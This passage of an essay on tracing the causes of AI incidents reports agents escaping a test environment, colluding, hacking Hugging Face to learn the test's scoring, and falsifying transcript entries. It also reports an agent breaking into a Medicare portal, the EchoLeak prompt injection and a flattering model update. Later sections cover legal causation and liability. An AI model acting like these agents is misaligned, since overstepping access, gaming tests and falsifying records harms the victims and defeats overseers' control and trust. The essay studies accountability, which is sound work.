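Rerunning the agent may not make up for missing logs, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. If the hidden email makes the agent turn off the disinfection once in every 1,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that 100 reruns would all be harmless (0.999^100). Ezell and colleagues therefore want incident reports to include the exact model version and the settings that control this randomness. For serious incidents, they also want developers to give investigators secure access to the model.

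A complete log might still not explain an agent's behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which is useful evidence, but this text doesn't always match how the model reached its answer. For example, researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private information, a flaw called EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from public sources whether Copilot had failed to distinguish these instructions from the user's or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The two failures might need different repairs.

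Causes in training are even harder to trace. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made one of its models excessively flattering. OpenAI had all the records, but it could say only that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem.

Outsiders usually have much less evidence. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news stories and voluntary reports, which rarely include logs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still "nascent". It mentions an attempt to draw fault trees by having language models infer possible causes from incident reports. This method could suggest where to look, but it can't recover logs missing from the reports.

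### How OpenAI found its own agents

Two incidents in 2026 tested how well tracing works in practice. Neither was a catastrophe, and in both the developer eventually cooperated.

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Some escaped the test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to its August technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

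On July 19, an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity inside their network. They had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face until the next day, when they found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. The two companies identified the attacker only by comparing OpenAI's files with Hugging Face's records.

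OpenAI might have prevented the attack if it had followed up an earlier warning. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were leaving messages for one another on an internal system. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI now says some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The on-call staff's advice is therefore also part of the chain of causes, as a human link.

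### What the August study reconstructed

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the most detailed attempt so far to work out what a group of AI agents did and why. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

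In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had carried out the attack to find answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, but Wijk and colleagues found that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible to solve in the intended way. They had worked out answers that would have passed, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject those answers. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, and the agents had inferred it from a published paper about the test. A false assumption therefore seems to have been one of the causes of the attack.

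The researchers had unusually good access, but their records still had gaps:

- They estimate that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.
- The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the researchers had to estimate them.
- About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The ones they found were small tests and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.
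- OpenAI had deactivated the research model and locked it away, so nobody could rerun it to test an explanation.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the researchers had AI agents do much of the analysis, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The researchers saw no sign of deliberate deception, but they weren't confident they would have detected it. They also say the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time available.

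The researchers don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards for the test. The researchers thought these would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but didn't examine whether the safeguards would have stopped the attack.

The most important open question is how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI had limited the study to seven other questions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked the researchers to look only at a short period in July. OpenAI's own report contains some clues. The company had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. As early as May, agents in training had responded to accidentally impossible tasks by leaving notes for one another, and some agents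 in the July attack came from training during that period.

These clues suggest an explanation but don't test it. Testing it might involve training a similar model without the impossible tasks and seeing whether it behaved better, which could be very expensive. METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

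### A breach that nobody noticed

The other incident took much longer to come to light. On June 18, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened non-public files. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on September 10, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports.

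Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a fuller timeline, based on documents that a minister released in November. OpenAI's security team had noted the breach internally by August 12, after a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI took another four weeks to report it by email to a public address for security tips. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach until nine days after the email was sent.

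Hugging Face had detected the attack on its systems. In the Medicare case, however, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. The discovery therefore depended on OpenAI keeping its records, searching them and deciding to tell someone. If the agent had belonged to a customer who kept logs for 30 days, the logs would have been gone by July 18, more than three weeks before OpenAI's email.

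OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. It has also called the breach accidental. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why a request to research medical spending led to a break-in, which is again a question about training.

Searching old records for such cases is expensive. In October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, and it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents. Monitoring agents while they run is much faster. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the Australian parliament that OpenAI now does this and that it had reported a later breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

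The Australian government plans to require reports of such incidents within a fixed time. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says companies that report promptly should get some protection from penalties. That seems sensible, because a company that expects punishment for what it finds has a reason not to search its logs.

### From "can cause" to "did cause"

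Suppose all of a chatbot's logs have been lost, but experiments show that the chatbot makes attacks more likely to succeed. This is a general claim, like the claim that smoking causes lung cancer, and lawyers call it general causation. A victim who sues has to prove particular causation, meaning that the chatbot caused the attack that harmed them.

One way to bridge the gap is the probability of causation:

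(RR − 1)/RR

The relative risk (RR) is the risk with the system divided by the risk without it. If a chatbot's help raises an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 8%, RR is 8/5 = 1.6, and the probability of causation is (1.6 − 1)/1.6 = 0.375.

Suppose 100 attackers all get help. Eight succeed, but five of those would have succeeded anyway, so the probability that the help made the difference in any one successful attack is 3/8, or 0.375. American and British civil courts usually require a claim to be "more likely than not" true, which means a probability above 0.5. On this evidence alone, the victims of any one attack would lose their lawsuit. They would need a relative risk above 2, the same doubling that one reading of Clymer and colleagues' definition requires.

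The formula assumes no confounding, meaning that attackers with and without help are otherwise alike. Suppose the attackers who used the chatbot were more skilled, and 7% of them would have succeeded without it. The relative risk would then be 8/7, and the probability of causation would be only 0.125.

The figure of 0.375 also assumes that the chatbot never foils an attack that would have succeeded without it. Suppose its advice misled all five attackers who would have succeeded alone, but enabled eight others to succeed. The success rates would still be 5% without the chatbot and 8% with it, but the chatbot would have made the difference in all eight successful attacks. If the advice can make some attacks fail, the true value is at least 0.375 and could be as high as 1.

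The relative risk itself is often uncertain. The trial with 153 novices gave an estimate of 1.4 for laboratory tasks, which corresponds to a probability of 0.29. But the upper end of its interval was 2.62, which corresponds to 0.62, so the trial can't show whether the probability is above or below 0.5.

A strict cut-off at 0.5 also gives odd results across many cases. If 1,000 attackers get help and 80 succeed, 30 of those attacks would have failed without the chatbot, but its developer would win all 80 lawsuits. If the help raised the success rate to 11% instead, the probability of causation would be 6/11, or about 0.55. The developer would then lose all 110 lawsuits, including 50 over attacks that would have happened anyway. The probability of causation is also a but-for probability, so it would be zero for both models A and B when either would have given the attacker everything he needed.

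Records of a particular case can change this estimate. If a transcript shows that the attacker had been stuck on one step for a year until the chatbot solved it, the probability that the chatbot made the difference is much higher than 0.375. If the chatbot only repeated what was already in his notebook, the probability is close to zero.

Investigators can rerun an AI agent, unlike an attacker, if they still have the right version. Suppose the waterworks agent turns off disinfection in 40 of 100 reruns with the hidden email and in 4 of 100 without it. The relative risk is 10, so under the same assumptions, the probability that the email caused the shutdown is about 0.9.

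### When the law presumes a cause

People who suffer harm usually have the fewest records, so some laws make it easier for them to prove what caused it. The most important example for AI is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Victims must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In certain situations, courts must presume some of these elements.

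- **Defect.** The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
- **Causal link.** The court presumes a link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically goes with such a defect.
- **Either or both.** The court presumes whatever the victim can't prove if technical or scientific complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect or a link is likely. The directive's recitals give the example of having to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

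The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

The townspeople who drank the water might argue that agent software is defective if it obeys hidden instructions in an email. If the court agreed, it might well presume the causal link, because their illnesses are typical of untreated water. They might have more trouble if the supplier had deleted its logs under an ordinary privacy policy. The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so the supplier could argue that it had nothing to disclose. The presumption for complex cases might still help the townspeople.

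The directive doesn't define how probable "likely" is. The presumption could help victims a great deal in countries whose courts normally require near certainty. But a probability of 0.375 would probably be too low even there, unless a court interpreted "likely" loosely.

The directive also compensates only individuals, so Hugging Face and Services Australia couldn't have used it even if the breaches had fallen under EU law. It covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that the person never uses for work. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could include some downloadable models. A company that builds such a model into its own product can still be liable for it. A terrorist's part in an attack wouldn't reduce the manufacturer's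 liability, but the victims would first have to establish that a chatbot's dangerous answer was a defect. The European Commission had proposed separate presumptions for fault-based AI cases, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

American courts have sometimes helped victims who can't identify which company or person harmed them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he wasn't responsible. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), many companies had made a drug to an identical formula, and women whose mothers had taken it decades earlier couldn't tell whose pills had harmed them. The same court allowed claims against the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares.

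A court could extend this approach to a case in which an attacker used one of five equivalent chatbots and then wiped his computer. A developer whose chatbot had 40% of the market would be liable for 40% of the damages. But chatbots are less alike than pills made to one formula, and market share is a poor guide to which one an attacker would choose, since he might well prefer the one with the weakest safeguards.

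A law can also change what has to be proved. The Australian review suggested making it an offence if a company's model causes harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. A prosecutor would still have to show what the model did, but perhaps not which part of its training made it do so.

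### Would a catastrophe leave a trail?

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had advantages that might be missing after a catastrophe. The attacker and the victim were both technology companies with detailed logs, the agents had written down much of their reasoning, and everyone involved was still able to work.

A pandemic would be much harder to trace back to an AI system. Nothing in a virus shows who explained how to grow it. The attacker might be dead, and might have used a downloaded model on a laptop he later destroyed. Investigators would also have to find the source of the outbreak before they could establish an AI system's role, and that alone can take years. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about how COVID-19 began. The FBI took until 2008 to name the man it held responsible for the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001, which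 killed five people. An expert panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax had come from.

In a slow catastrophe, companies may delete the records before anyone knows they matter. If society came to depend on AI over 20 years and then collapsed, companies that kept logs for two years would have records of only the last tenth of that period. Under the EU directive, the right to sue also expires, normally ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear.

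Courts might also be of little help. If a company owed $10 million for each death, a million deaths would cost it $10 trillion, which no AI company could pay. After a nuclear war, there might be no working courts, and the people who understood the AI system might be dead.

Fast tracing would matter most while the catastrophe was still under way. OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, but Services Australia heard about the Medicare breach only after about 12 weeks. An outbreak that doubles every week would be twice as large after one week and about 4,000 times as large after 12. Finding the chatbot that helped the attacker could show whether anyone else had received the same instructions, though it wouldn't stop the virus.

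However, investigators would put far more effort into a catastrophe than into a break-in at a statistics portal. Governments could order every AI company to search its records, and a company that had stored the attacker's conversations might find them within hours. The chances of tracing the harm to the AI system are therefore fairly good if the attacker used a hosted chatbot that kept logs, and poor if he used a downloaded model.

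In either case, it would be too late to start keeping records once the catastrophe had begun. Storing conversations about weapons for longer would help, but somebody would also have to keep a copy somewhere the disaster wouldn't reach.
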